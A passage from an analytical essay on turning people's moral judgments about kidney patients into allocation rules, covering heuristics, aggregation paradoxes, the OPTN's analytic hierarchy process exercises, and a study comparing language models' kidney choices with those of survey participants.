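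Nobody can observe the idealised judgment, so the designer has to decide which changes count as improvements. Hardly anyone would object to removing the effects of tiredness, but removing sympathy is more contentious. Several interviewees hoped that AI would be impartial, but P8 and P10 worried that it would lack empathy, and P10 called the loss of the human element the scariest prospect.

Fried, in a commentary on Sunstein, asks how anyone can tell whether a moral intuition is a heuristic for some other principle or a principle in its own right. The car buyers presumably wanted to survive, so their choice could be called an error by that standard. P18's rule is an error if judged by the number of children who lose a parent, but P18 did not accept that standard. Someone who cares only about total life-years could call waiting time a crude proxy for need, and someone who cares about fairness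 could reply that maximising life-years is itself a rule of thumb that usually helps people but sometimes wrongs them.

Sunstein's claim is most convincing when the standard for judging a rule is the respondent's own aim. A designer needs only an accurate record of what the respondent said, and no moral theory, to point out that the rule fails to serve its stated purpose.

### Simple rules as the better rules

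In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) argues that ignoring information can improve decisions, including moral ones. One of his examples is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments but divided his own retirement money equally among the options. Later studies found that equal division did better than Markowitz's method on various financial criteria, even when the method had ten years of stock data to learn from. With 50 options, the method would need about 500 years of data to do better. As with the fitted weights that Dawes studied, estimates from limited data introduced more error than treating everything equally did.

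A computer can run a sophisticated method in a moment and still do worse than a simple rule, because the method's inputs are uncertain. This reason for using simple rules differs from the familiar one that they save effort. If life-year estimates or moral weights are uncertain enough, a designer of allocation software might also do better with a simple rule.

Gigerenzer also warns about partial repairs, drawing on what economists call the theory of the second best. When one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily bring the outcome closer to the best. Something similar can happen with a person's shortcuts. Suppose that, on reflection, she would give 0.12 points per life-year, 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per year of waiting. In practice, she overrates a dependent at 1 point and ignores waiting time. Patient A would gain 10 life-years, has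 one dependent and has waited 7 years. Patient B would gain 15 life-years, has no dependents and has waited 2 years.

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her considered weights | 2.4 | 2.0 | A |
| Both shortcuts | 2.2 | 1.8 | A |
| Only the dependents weight corrected | 1.7 | 1.8 | B |

Her two shortcuts offset each other, so a designer who corrected only the dependents weight would make her right answer wrong. Correcting only the missing waiting time would not change the answer, since A would still lead by 2.9 to 2.0.

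A separate defence of simple rules is that human thought is limited, so people sensibly rely on such rules when little is at stake and think harder when the stakes rise. Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Resource-rational moral judgment* with a story about a doctor who faces a line of ten patients. Fifty participants read a version in which the patients' symptoms ranged from low to medium severity, and another 50 read one in which they ranged from medium to high. The gap in severity between the first patient in line and the sickest was the same in both. On a scale from 1 to 7, the acceptability of treating the first in line fell from 5.6 in the milder version to 4.0 in the more serious one, while the acceptability of treating someone else first rose from 4.2 to 5.4.

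Wu and colleagues read this as evidence that people put in more effort when the effort is more worthwhile. But people might instead weigh severity carefully in both versions and think that the step from moderate to severe illness matters more than the step from mild to moderate. The ratings alone cannot distinguish extra thought from a moral view about severe illness.

*Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* turns the idea into a standard for how people ought to decide. A person follows simple maxims except in specific circumstances that can be described precisely. The maxims approximate the judgments she would reach by assessing the consequences of each act. That suggests a useful format for software, a simple rule with a short list of exceptions. But the justification is for agents with limited powers of thought. Software can easily add up six features for every patient on a list, so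 the justification doesn't extend to programming a machine with a rule that people use only to save effort.

Gigerenzer's argument from uncertainty also applies to machines, but only where success can be measured. Investors can count their money. The airline managers he describes, who treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, could check whether the customer bought again, and their rule proved more accurate than a complex statistical model. In his framework, one strategy is better than another in a given environment "as measured by some currency". In kidney allocation, the moral dispute is about which currency to use. If the currency is life-years, a simple rule can perform better or worse than the alternatives. But if people disagree about how life-years compare with waiting time, no experiment on accuracy can show that tallying gets the comparison right.

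Gigerenzer says his theory does not tell people what their moral goals should be, though it can help them reach those goals. He had earlier written, in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008), that heuristics "are not normative ideals". His findings can guide the factual parts of an allocation rule, such as predicting survival. They can also help predict what a respondent would choose, since her later answers can be used to check the prediction. A simple moral rule needs some other defence, such as being easy for patients to understand or hard for hospitals to manipulate.

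### Keeping surveys out of policy

Others would deny that survey responses should set allocation policy at all. A respondent may know little about transplantation, spends only a few minutes on invented patients, never meets the people her answers affect, and does not have to defend her rule to anyone. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Tong and colleagues in which kidney specialists gave priority to health factors and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers, who can at least be held to account.

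People's choices can also be a poor guide to their values. In figures that Gigerenzer cites from Denmark and Sweden, 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said they were willing to donate an organ after death, but only about 4% of Danes were potential donors, compared with about 86% of Swedes. The main difference was the default. Danes had to opt in, Swedes had to opt out, and most people in both countries did nothing. An observer who inferred values from the registers would have concluded that Danes hardly cared about donation. The layout, examples and briefing of a kidney survey can also influence answers, even though it has no legal default.

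Some popular judgments may also be unfair. P14, P15 and P18 opposed using social factors such as criminal records because the kidney system could add to existing biases. Their objection would be just as strong even if most respondents disagreed.

These are good reasons not to turn survey results directly into law, but weaker reasons to ignore the results, because somebody has to choose the weights and committee members use shortcuts too. Krütli and colleagues found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different allocation policies, so leaving the choice to professionals changes whose values count. Gigerenzer adds that a moral theory is unlikely to be useful if it doesn't account for how minds work. A committee could treat a respondent's rule as evidence of a moral consideration, then decide in public whether to adopt it. To do that, the committee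 needs to know whether the respondent holds the rule as a principle or used it only to save effort.

### Dependents and age

Considering only whether a patient has dependents, and not how many, saves little effort. For P18, the rule seems to express a value, though P18 also admitted not knowing how to feel about weighing one child's loss against another's. It is less clear whether the rule expresses a value for P3 and P9. Keswani and colleagues list them among the people who used it, but also among those who gave priority to patients through whom more people would benefit, a standard that gives a parent of four a stronger claim than a parent of one.

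An interviewer could ask a respondent, "If two patients were alike except that one has one child and the other has four, would you toss a coin?" If she says yes, she thinks extra children add nothing, and copying her rule would be faithful to her view. If she chooses the parent of four, she thinks extra children do count, and she probably left them out because other features seemed more important. A designer could then use the number of children as a tie-breaker, or ask her how many life-years the extra children can outweigh.

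People mostly use age in place of life expectancy to save effort or make up for missing information. The case for correcting a heuristic is strongest here, because life expectancy is a fact about the world and software can estimate it from more than age. The designer should still check that the fuller estimate predicts better than age alone, because Gigerenzer's warning about elaborate methods applies here. If the fuller estimate does predict better, a respondent who cares only about years gained should want the software to use it.

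Some people also give the young priority for having had less life. Two questions can separate the reasons:

- A 45-year-old would gain 12 years and a 60-year-old would gain 15. Who should get the kidney?
- Both would gain 12 years. Does it matter who is younger?

A person who uses age only as a proxy for life expectancy should choose the 60-year-old in the first case and say no in the second. Someone who still prefers the younger patient in the second case thinks age matters in itself, so replacing age with life expectancy would remove part of their view. Whether policy should include that part is a separate question. P9, for example, objected to age discrimination and thought everyone should be "treated and kept alive".

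### Small differences and past drinking

People ignore small differences for several reasons, so this rule can save effort, express a value, or both. One reason is that they distrust the numbers. Suppose the error in the estimated life-year gap between two patients is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 years, and the designer knows nothing else about them. The patient with the higher estimate would actually gain more in about 63% of pairs with an estimated gap of 2 years, and in about 95% of pairs with an estimated gap of 10 years.

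A gap of two years is therefore weak evidence, but someone whose only worry is imprecision should still give it a small weight instead of ignoring it. Imprecision also cannot explain every use of the rule. In Comparison 2, P18 ignored a two-year difference in waiting time, which a hospital can look up exactly.

The value behind the rule may be that trivial differences should not decide who gets a kidney. Respondents' use of coin tosses when patients differed by one drink a week suggests that many people believe this. An interviewer could test it by asking: "The numbers are exact, and the patients differ only in that one has waited two years longer. Should that patient come first?" If the respondent says yes, she was simplifying. If she prefers a lottery, she seems to hold the rule as a principle, and the interviewer should then show her three patients whose small differences produce a circular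 ranking. An allocation system cannot follow her rule in that case, so even someone who strongly favors copying human judgments would have to ask her to accept an exception.

The use of past drinking needs the most scrutiny, because some interviewees used it to make predictions and others to assign blame. Keswani and colleagues call these reasons forward-looking and backward-looking. They name seven participants who judged lifestyle for forward-looking reasons and three (P8, P9 and P12) who held habits such as drinking or smoking against a patient for backward-looking reasons.

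The forward-looking group uses drinking as a shortcut for predicting the outcome, and doctors can check how well it predicts. If it predicts poorly, these respondents have no reason to count it. The designer also has to avoid adding a separate penalty for drinking when an estimate of life-years already reflects the risk of relapse, because that would count the same risk twice.

The backward-looking group counts drinking against a patient because of a value they hold, so better prediction would not change their judgment. P8 thought past behaviour should "absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned of the danger. The interviewer therefore needs to ask whether the drinking would still count if doctors were certain that the patient would never drink again, and whether it would count if nobody had told her of the risk. The first answer shows whether the respondent is punishing past drinking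 or predicting future drinking. The second shows whether the respondent cares about drinking itself or about ignoring a warning, and a model would need a separate feature for an ignored warning.

If she keeps the rule after both questions, it probably belongs in a model of her judgment, but it may not belong in policy. The US rule against ranking listed patients by whether substance use caused their disease applies regardless of survey results.

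### Asking the person to review the rule

The same kind of questioning can be a standard procedure that takes perhaps ten minutes per rule. It resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together.

1. State the rule back in plain words, and let the person correct it.
2. Ask what the rule is for, before showing any difficult cases.
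3. Show a case where the rule gives an awkward result.
4. Show a case where the main alternative gives an awkward result too.
5. Ask whether she wants to keep the rule, add an exception, replace it or leave the question open, and ask why.
6. Repeat the question with new patients a week or two later.

Asking for the purpose first gives the designer a standard that comes from the respondent. The fourth step prevents the interviewer from steering her. Almost any rule looks bad when tested on a case chosen to expose its flaws, so a respondent who sees a counterexample only to her own rule may abandon it for a worse one.

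An invented record for the any-or-none rule might look like this.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Rule | Any dependents give a patient priority; extra ones make no difference |
| Purpose | To spare children the loss of a parent |
| Case against the rule | Two patients differ only in having one child and four children; the rule calls for a coin toss |
| Case against counting | At 0.5 points per child and 0.12 per life-year, five more children outweigh 20 more life-years |
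| Decision | Keep the rule, but choose the parent of four if everything else is equal |
| Reason | More children matter, but not enough to cost another patient years of life |
| Two weeks later | Same decision with new patients |

The designer can encode this decision as a rule with one exception. If the respondent replaces the rule instead, the designer should stop using her old answers to train that part of the model. If she leaves the question open, the model should represent her as undecided.

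The form should not have an option already selected. Gigerenzer describes an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein in which Americans imagined moving to a new state and could effortlessly confirm or change their status as organ donors. More than 80% ended up as donors when being a donor was the default, and about half as many when it was not. A form with "keep the rule" already ticked could make respondents look far more committed to their rules than they are.

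Some people will keep a rule without being able to say why. The rule may still be more than a shortcut, since people can hold firm moral views that they find hard to put into words. The interviewer should record that the person could not give a reason, and the committee can decide how much weight to give an undefended view.

### Does reflection improve judgments?

There is good evidence that talking through a decision can change it. Of the four interviewees who changed their minds about a feature, P8 and P11 changed theirs about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. P13 had rejected weekly work hours, but began to use them in Comparison 2 as a sign of quality of life, noting that this conflicted with their earlier view. Keswani and colleagues treat such changes as learning. P13 could have been learning, since they gave a reason for the change, but they could also have used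 the work hours because they were on the screen. Nobody checked whether P13 still held the new view a week later.

Research on hurried judgments is also inconsistent. If reflection reliably led people towards weighing outcomes, time pressure and other mental burdens should push them back towards fixed rules. Wu and colleagues cite several studies that found this, one that found no effect and one that found the opposite. Even consistent results would show only which judgments take more thought, and those judgments are not always better.

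A researcher needs a standard to call a change an improvement, just as she needs one to call a rule an error. Correcting a misunderstanding is an improvement by almost anyone's standard, and so is bringing a rule into line with the purpose the person stated at the start. But when someone replaces one value with another, such as by no longer caring about a patient's past drinking, a researcher can show at most that the new view is informed, stable and consistent with the person's other answers.

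An experiment could at least detect changes that the procedure itself causes. Researchers could take people who use the any-or-none rule and randomly vary which awkward case they see first. If 70% keep the rule in one order and 40% in the other, the order determines the answer for a large share of them, and their final answers deserve little more trust than their first ones. A third group should answer the same pairs again without discussing them, because some people will change their answers anyway. Keswani and colleagues interviewed each person once and had no such comparison group, so it is still unknown whether reflection improves judgments about kidney patients.

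## From many people's judgments to one allocation rule

People who have carefully reviewed their own rules can still disagree, but an allocation system can follow only one policy, so somebody has to combine their judgments. Freedman and colleagues made an early attempt for kidneys, using survey responses to build a working matching algorithm. They tested it only in simulation, as a proof of concept.

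### From survey answers to scores

They began with the open-ended survey mentioned earlier, in which 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each named four features to consider and four to exclude. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped features that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility. They considered only categories that had more supporters than opponents, and kept the three most popular:

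- age (80 for, 10 against)
- health behaviour, such as diet and drug use (53 for, 5 against)
- general health unrelated to the kidneys (44 for, 9 against)

Dependents came fourth, so the experiment left them out. Only 8 people named a patient's expected future, a category that included life expectancy. The experiment therefore included age, which many people treat as a proxy for years gained, but not years gained.

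The second survey, the one with 28 pairs drawn from eight invented patients, produced 8,092 answers. The researchers pooled the answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, written this time as a ratio:

P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Here p(i) is patient i's score. Taking logarithms of the scores gives the version based on differences. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

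| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | none | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | none | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | none | 23.6% | 0.011 |
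| 70 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The top patient's score is more than four times the next patient's, which means the model predicts that about 81% of answers will favour her (1 / 1.236), but doesn't mean that saving her is four times as important. Pooled scores also don't distinguish disagreement from doubt. The model predicts that the 30-year-old frequent drinker will beat the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank in about 60% of answers. That could be because 60% of people firmly prefer the younger patient and 40% the older one, or because everyone is torn. The difference matters because a coin toss might suit people who are torn but would not settle a firm disagreement.

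### From scores to matches

The matching algorithm's first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. Its second run considers only solutions with that number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. In the earlier example of one type A patient who can swap with either of two type B patients, both swaps give two transplants. If one type B patient is the 30-year-old with cancer who rarely drank (score 0.236) and the other is the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank (0.070), the younger patient gets the kidney.

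Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. The restriction matters because the seven lower scores in the table add up to about 0.48, less than the top score alone. An algorithm that maximised the total score would therefore save one patient of the top type rather than seven patients, one of each other type.

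The researchers then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm. Patient-donor pairs joined and left the pool every day, and each proposed match had a 50% chance of going ahead, because many real matches fail late for medical or logistical reasons. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of every patient type, while the algorithm that used the scores matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Using the scores substantially raised the match rates of the three highest-scoring types and lowered those of the three lowest.

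Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB blood, or both. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give one only to a type AB patient. These pairs compete for few matches, so a tie-break often decides whether they get one. Other pairs found matches at about the same rate under both algorithms. A 70-year-old who drank heavily would therefore lose little from the new priorities if her pair was easy to match, but much more if she had type O blood.

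In a last experiment, the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. This can change which solution is chosen. Suppose one solution includes one patient each of the top and bottom types, and another includes two patients of the second type. The original scores favour the first solution (1.003 to 0.472), but the evenly spaced ones favour the second (1.998 to 1.993). In the simulations, however, the matches hardly changed. A ranking of patient types may therefore be enough if a designer only needs to break ties. That would be convenient, because the kidney interviewees could rank features but could not give exact weights.

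### Later use and criticism

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Each feature had only two values, the participants may not have represented the public, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The researchers say a real system should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

Keswani and colleagues later drew on the study's list of features for their interviews. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) also drew on it for a survey of the British public.

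Keswani and colleagues also criticise this experiment, along with several others, for assuming stable preferences and a linear formula. The criticism about stability is fair, since each participant saw each pair only once and the survey could not have detected a change of mind. The criticism about linearity applies less well, because the simulations used a separate score for each of the eight patients, so the effect of drinking, for example, could differ between young and old. Pooling everyone's judgments seems the more serious limitation, because a single set of scores cannot show that different people used different rules.

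### A majority vote that goes in a circle

Suppose three people each decide on one feature, and three patients are waiting:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| Z | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Ana looks only at life-years and ranks the patients X, Y, Z. Ben looks only at dependents and ranks them Z, X, Y. Chloe looks only at waiting time and ranks them Y, Z, X. If they vote on two patients at a time:

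- X beats Y, with the votes of Ana and Ben.
- Y beats Z, with the votes of Ana and Chloe.
- Z beats X, with the votes of Ben and Chloe.

Each of the three people has consistent preferences, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. This is called Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. The vote works exactly like tallying, with people in place of features, so a group of people who each follow a very simple rule can produce the same cycle as one person who counts points.

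A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled answers would give all three patients the same score, hiding the circle as it did for one person's circle among P, Q and R. Each patient comes first on one list, second on another and third on the remaining one, so any voting method that treats all voters alike and all patients alike must also produce a tie. A lottery among X, Y and Z would be consistent with that tie.

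Less symmetrical cases are harder. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The method should work for any set of rankings, place one option above another if everyone does, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

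People who use weighted sums instead of heuristics can also produce majority circles if their weights differ enough. But people with similar weights mostly disagree about close cases, and a compromise between their weights will be near each person's view. Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about patients who differ greatly, and there is no obvious middle position between "only life-years" and "only dependents".

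### An average that nobody believes in

A designer could avoid the circle by averaging the three people's weights, which would give each feature a third of the total. The new rule would trade features off against one another, which none of the three people does.

It also depends on how the designer puts the features on a common scale. She might divide each feature by the largest value she expects, such as 25 for life-years, 3 for dependents and 10 for years of waiting. If she expected up to six dependents, she would divide that feature by 6 instead.

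| Patient | Total with dependents out of 3 | Total with dependents out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 + 0.33 + 0.20 = 1.33 | 0.80 + 0.17 + 0.20 = 1.17 |
| Y | 0.60 + 0 + 0.70 = 1.30 | 0.60 + 0 + 0.70 = 1.30 |
| Z | 0.40 + 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.57 | 0.40 + 0.33 + 0.50 = 1.23 |

Z gets the kidney in one case and Y in the other. Ana, Ben and Chloe have not changed their minds about anything.

Averaging also treats a moral objection as a low number. If one person gives past drinking a weight of 0.4 and another gives it zero because she thinks counting it is unfair, the average is 0.2, and she would object to that weight for the same reason.

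Voting on the features separately does not avoid the problem. Suppose one person wants to count only life-years and dependents, another only life-years and waiting time, and a third only dependents and waiting time. Each feature has a two-to-one majority, so all three go into the rule, and each person gets a feature they wanted to exclude. Freedman and colleagues chose their features by this kind of count.

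Another approach is to build a model of each person and let the models vote on each case. This keeps each person's rule intact, but it can let a narrow majority decide the outcome every time. If 11 of 20 people put life-years first, they win every vote in which the patients differ on life-years, and the nine who care most about waiting time have no effect on the result. Averaging would have given those nine some influence.

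Keswani and colleagues suggest citizen assemblies, in which selected people discuss an issue and try to reach a consensus. Discussion can reveal that two people with different rules share a reason, or that one of them misunderstood a feature, but it may not produce agreement. In Hannover, Oedingen and colleagues gave each participant five stickers to place on the criteria they thought most important, then invited the group to discuss the resulting ranking. After about two hours, the groups still had not reached a decision. An assembly would have more time and a duty to report, though it would face the same disagreements.

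### The analytic hierarchy process

The OPTN asked the transplant community to compare goals for its planned points systems using the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for decisions with several goals. Participants compare two goals at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A calculation then turns the ratings into a weight for each goal.

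Suppose a committee member rates urgency 2 against waiting time, waiting time 4 against a short distance from the donor, and urgency 6 against distance. Each rating also fixes its opposite, so waiting time gets 1/2 against urgency. To find the weights, multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide by the total of the three results. (Saaty's own calculation uses matrix algebra, but with three goals the answer is the same.)

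| | Urgency | Waiting | Distance | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Waiting | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32% |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9% |

A separate scale converts the facts about each patient into a number from 0 to 1 for each goal. A patient with 0.5 for urgency, 0.8 for waiting and 1 for distance scores 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 1, or about 0.64.

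The method includes a check for contradictions. The member rated urgency twice as important as waiting time and waiting time four times as important as distance, which implies that urgency is eight times as important as distance, but the member said six. Saaty's consistency ratio compares such gaps with those in random ratings. He recommended keeping the ratio below about 10%, and here it is under 1%.

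This check works badly for someone who follows a strict feature order. Suppose she puts urgency far above waiting time and waiting time far above distance, and rates each comparison 9. To be consistent, she would have to rate urgency 81 against distance, but the scale stops at 9. Her consistency ratio is then about 48%, so the check would mark her judgments as inconsistent even though she follows an orderly rule.

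The check can also miss conflict within a group. Ana, Ben and Chloe might each rate their own feature 9 against the other two, and rate those two as equal. A common way to combine three people's ratings is to multiply them and take the cube root. For life-years against dependents, the result is the cube root of 9 × 1/9 × 1, which is 1. Every other comparison also gives 1, so the combined ratings are perfectly consistent and give each feature a third of the weight.

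Researchers applied the method to organ transplantation long before the OPTN did. Taherkhani, Sepehri and colleagues (2019), in *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria*, trace this use to the 1990s, when Koch and Rowell's list of criteria included a patient's intelligence and social recognition. The method gives a weight to any criterion on the list, whether or not it belongs there. In their own study, Taherkhani and colleagues asked ten Iranian experts to rate criteria and allowed for vague answers by treating a 7, for example, as "around 7". Medical emergency received the highest weight.

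### The kidney exercise of 2022

*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results of the OPTN's kidney exercise. Between 27 January and 23 March 2022, 431 people compared eight goals in pairs, with 28 possible pairs. The form described each goal as a type of patient, such as a medically urgent patient who can no longer get dialysis, a child, someone who once donated an organ, or someone who has waited 10 to 15 years. Urgency ranked as the most important goal, and placement efficiency, described as a patient a short drive from the donor's hospital, ranked as the least important.

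The report warns that the exercise is not a public opinion survey. Of the participants, 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1%, or about four people, were members of the general public or others. Larkin therefore presents the results both as they stand and with six groups weighted equally. With equal weights, each of those four people counts about 65 times as much as each hospital professional. Both versions involve a choice about whose views should matter, which the committee has to make itself.

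In comments, some participants described rules that they could not express through ratings. One wrote that a prior living donor "wins every time", and another comment placed urgent patients immediately behind prior donors, effectively ranking the features. Others wanted information missing from the form, such as whether a patient's behaviour had contributed to the emergency. One objected to counting urgency because hospitals could manipulate it.

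The kidney committee was to consider the weights alongside its own ratings and the legal requirements, then choose which policies to simulate. Simulation can correct a weakness of the exercise, since a person who gives waiting time a weight of 20% is unlikely to know how that would affect the waiting list. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) presents a new algorithm that cuts the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. With it, a single computer could simulate one year under each of 50,000 policies in about nine days instead of about 34 years.

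Pivo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations and highlighted four kidney policies that balance the goals differently. Committee members could explore the results on a website and then argue about outcomes, such as how many more children would get a kidney, instead of abstract percentages. They would still have to agree on one policy, and a vote among several can leave each one losing to another, as in the vote on X, Y and Z.

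### Continuous scoring, organ by organ

Alcorn reported in a talk abstract, *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP*, that the OPTN had held exercises for lungs, kidneys and pancreases and planned two more, for livers and hearts. Progress on the scores has been uneven.

- **Lungs:** the United States has used a composite score since 2023.
- **Kidneys and pancreases:** both exercises opened in January 2022, according to OPTN (2022), and the kidney committee was still working on the final design three years later (OPTN (2025) describes the weights it had considered).
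- **Hearts and livers:** neither had a composite score in use when federal officials stopped new work.

The pause that halted the heart score covered all new policy work on continuous scoring, according to HRSA's *Modernization in Action*. In a memo, HRSA (2025) asked for a plan to fix out-of-sequence allocation of lungs, and for safeguards before the next organ, such as the heart, moved to a score.

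Weights can change after people have agreed on them, as the lung score's did. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights as 25% for survival on the waiting list, 25% for survival after transplant, 25% for patient access (children and prior living donors), 15% for biology and 10% for placement efficiency. The agency's preliminary analysis in October 2025 linked the score's introduction to a rise in out-of-sequence allocation. In November, the board's emergency action, mentioned earlier, raised placement efficiency to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion, so waiting-list survival fell to 23.6%.

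Although the weight on waiting-list survival fell only from 25% to 23.6%, full points for efficiency now offset about 64% of the full points for waiting-list survival (15 / 23.6), up from 40% (10 / 25). Commenters on the HRSA page object that the board acted without prior public comment and against the unanimous advice of its lung committee. The new weights took effect while the formal process continued, and comments were still arriving on 3 July 2026. Participants in the kidney exercise had put placement efficiency last. Lungs differ from kidneys because they survive outside the body for less time, but the episode shows that a board can change the weights for practical reasons that a values exercise never covered.

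### What people want from automation

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 people in the UK whether an AI that allocates livers should learn from past human decisions or follow objectives that people program into it. Of these, 40.7% chose past decisions, 34.9% chose programmed objectives, and 24.4% were neutral. The difference between the first two groups, 70 people against 60, could easily be due to chance, so a designer cannot tell from this survey which method the public prefers.

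An AI that learns from past decisions removes the need to agree on weights, but it copies the habits and biases in those decisions. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues add that this kind of AI cannot easily carry out a policy change, such as improving access for a neglected group, without some programmed objective. They describe the answers as fairly intuitive responses from people who had little time to consider the issue.

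Most participants (69.2%) found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84.3% for medicine in general. Most also expected it to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans, but 73.3% thought it would be worse at taking account of individual circumstances, and 61.6% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. This last worry was the strongest predictor of finding AI unacceptable. About one in ten said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used, which would be a serious loss of donors if they acted on it.

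Participants also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. Accuracy got the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Interpretability's low rank is some evidence against the argument that a model must be faithful to human reasoning because people want to understand its decisions. It does not refute the argument, since people can want an explanation and still give more points to accuracy. Accuracy also has no clear meaning for the moral part of the choice.

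Keswani and colleagues report that 13 of 20 participants in the US kidney interviews saw a use for AI. Some of the uses were modest. Six people suggested filtering patients by criteria set in advance, and two wanted AI to carry out a strategy that human experts had chosen. Seventeen urged caution and substantial human oversight, and several mentioned errors or bias against marginalised groups. The interviewers had told everyone at the start that the study was about whether AI could help, and people who volunteer for online interviews may be more comfortable with technology than most.

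The British survey found similar support for human control, with 87.2% agreeing that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI. Oversight could mean approving the rule before use, checking its results for patterns of unfairness, or reversing individual decisions. Reversing decisions lets a committee correct mistakes, but it also brings back the committee's shortcuts, much as exceptions do in heart allocation.

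## Language models as judges of who gets the kidney

One could describe two patients to a chatbot and ask which should get the kidney, instead of surveying people and combining their answers. Chatbots run on language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and nobody has specified how much weight they should give each feature of a patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares such models' answers with people's. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai and Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce of Penn State first posted the study in 2025 and presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing.

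The researchers tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them. The human answers came from the experiments by McElfresh, Freedman, Boerstler and their colleagues.

Several news reports misidentified the people with whom the models were compared. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) says in its headline that AI's answer differs from a human doctor's. The headline of Подмосковье сегодня's *Кому достанется единственная почка?*, a Russian report, also contrasts AI with doctors, although the text mentions only people. Penn State's statement, also titled *Who Gets the Kidney?*, describes the participants as having "no specified medical training", and ETV Bharat's *Who Gets the Kidney?*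 kept that wording. The study therefore shows how the models differ from survey participants, and transplant doctors might have agreed with either.

### Drinking, age and dependents

The first test used 14 patient pairs from McElfresh and colleagues. The patients were aged 18 to 90 and had up to two drinks a day and up to two dependents. They differed in one feature in nine pairs and in several features in the other five. Each model answered the whole set 60 times with its earlier answers kept in its context, similar to a person remembering previous answers.

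When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. When the patients differed only in number of dependents, GPT-4o always chose the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer in 65% to 92% of its answers, depending on the pair. The models' choices also diverged when features favored different patients. Between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o always chose the 18-year-old, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time.

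In the second test, each model judged each of Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs 30 times. The table shows the percentage of the time each of the eight patients won. The last two columns show what a strict feature order would produce, with other illness as the last feature.

| Age, drinking, other illness | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Drinking, then age | Age, then drinking |
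|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rare, none | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30, rare, cancer | 77 | 74 | 83 | 85 | 81 | 86 | 86 |
| 30, frequent, none | 63 | 57 | 60 | 43 | 72 | 43 | 71 |
| 70, rare, none | 56 | 72 | 58 | 68 | 47 | 71 | 43 |
| 30, frequent, cancer | 44 | 29 | 42 | 34 | 53 | 29 | 57 |
| 70, rare, cancer | 36 | 43 | 41 | 51 | 31 | 57 | 29 |
| 70, frequent, none | 24 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
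| 70, frequent, cancer | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

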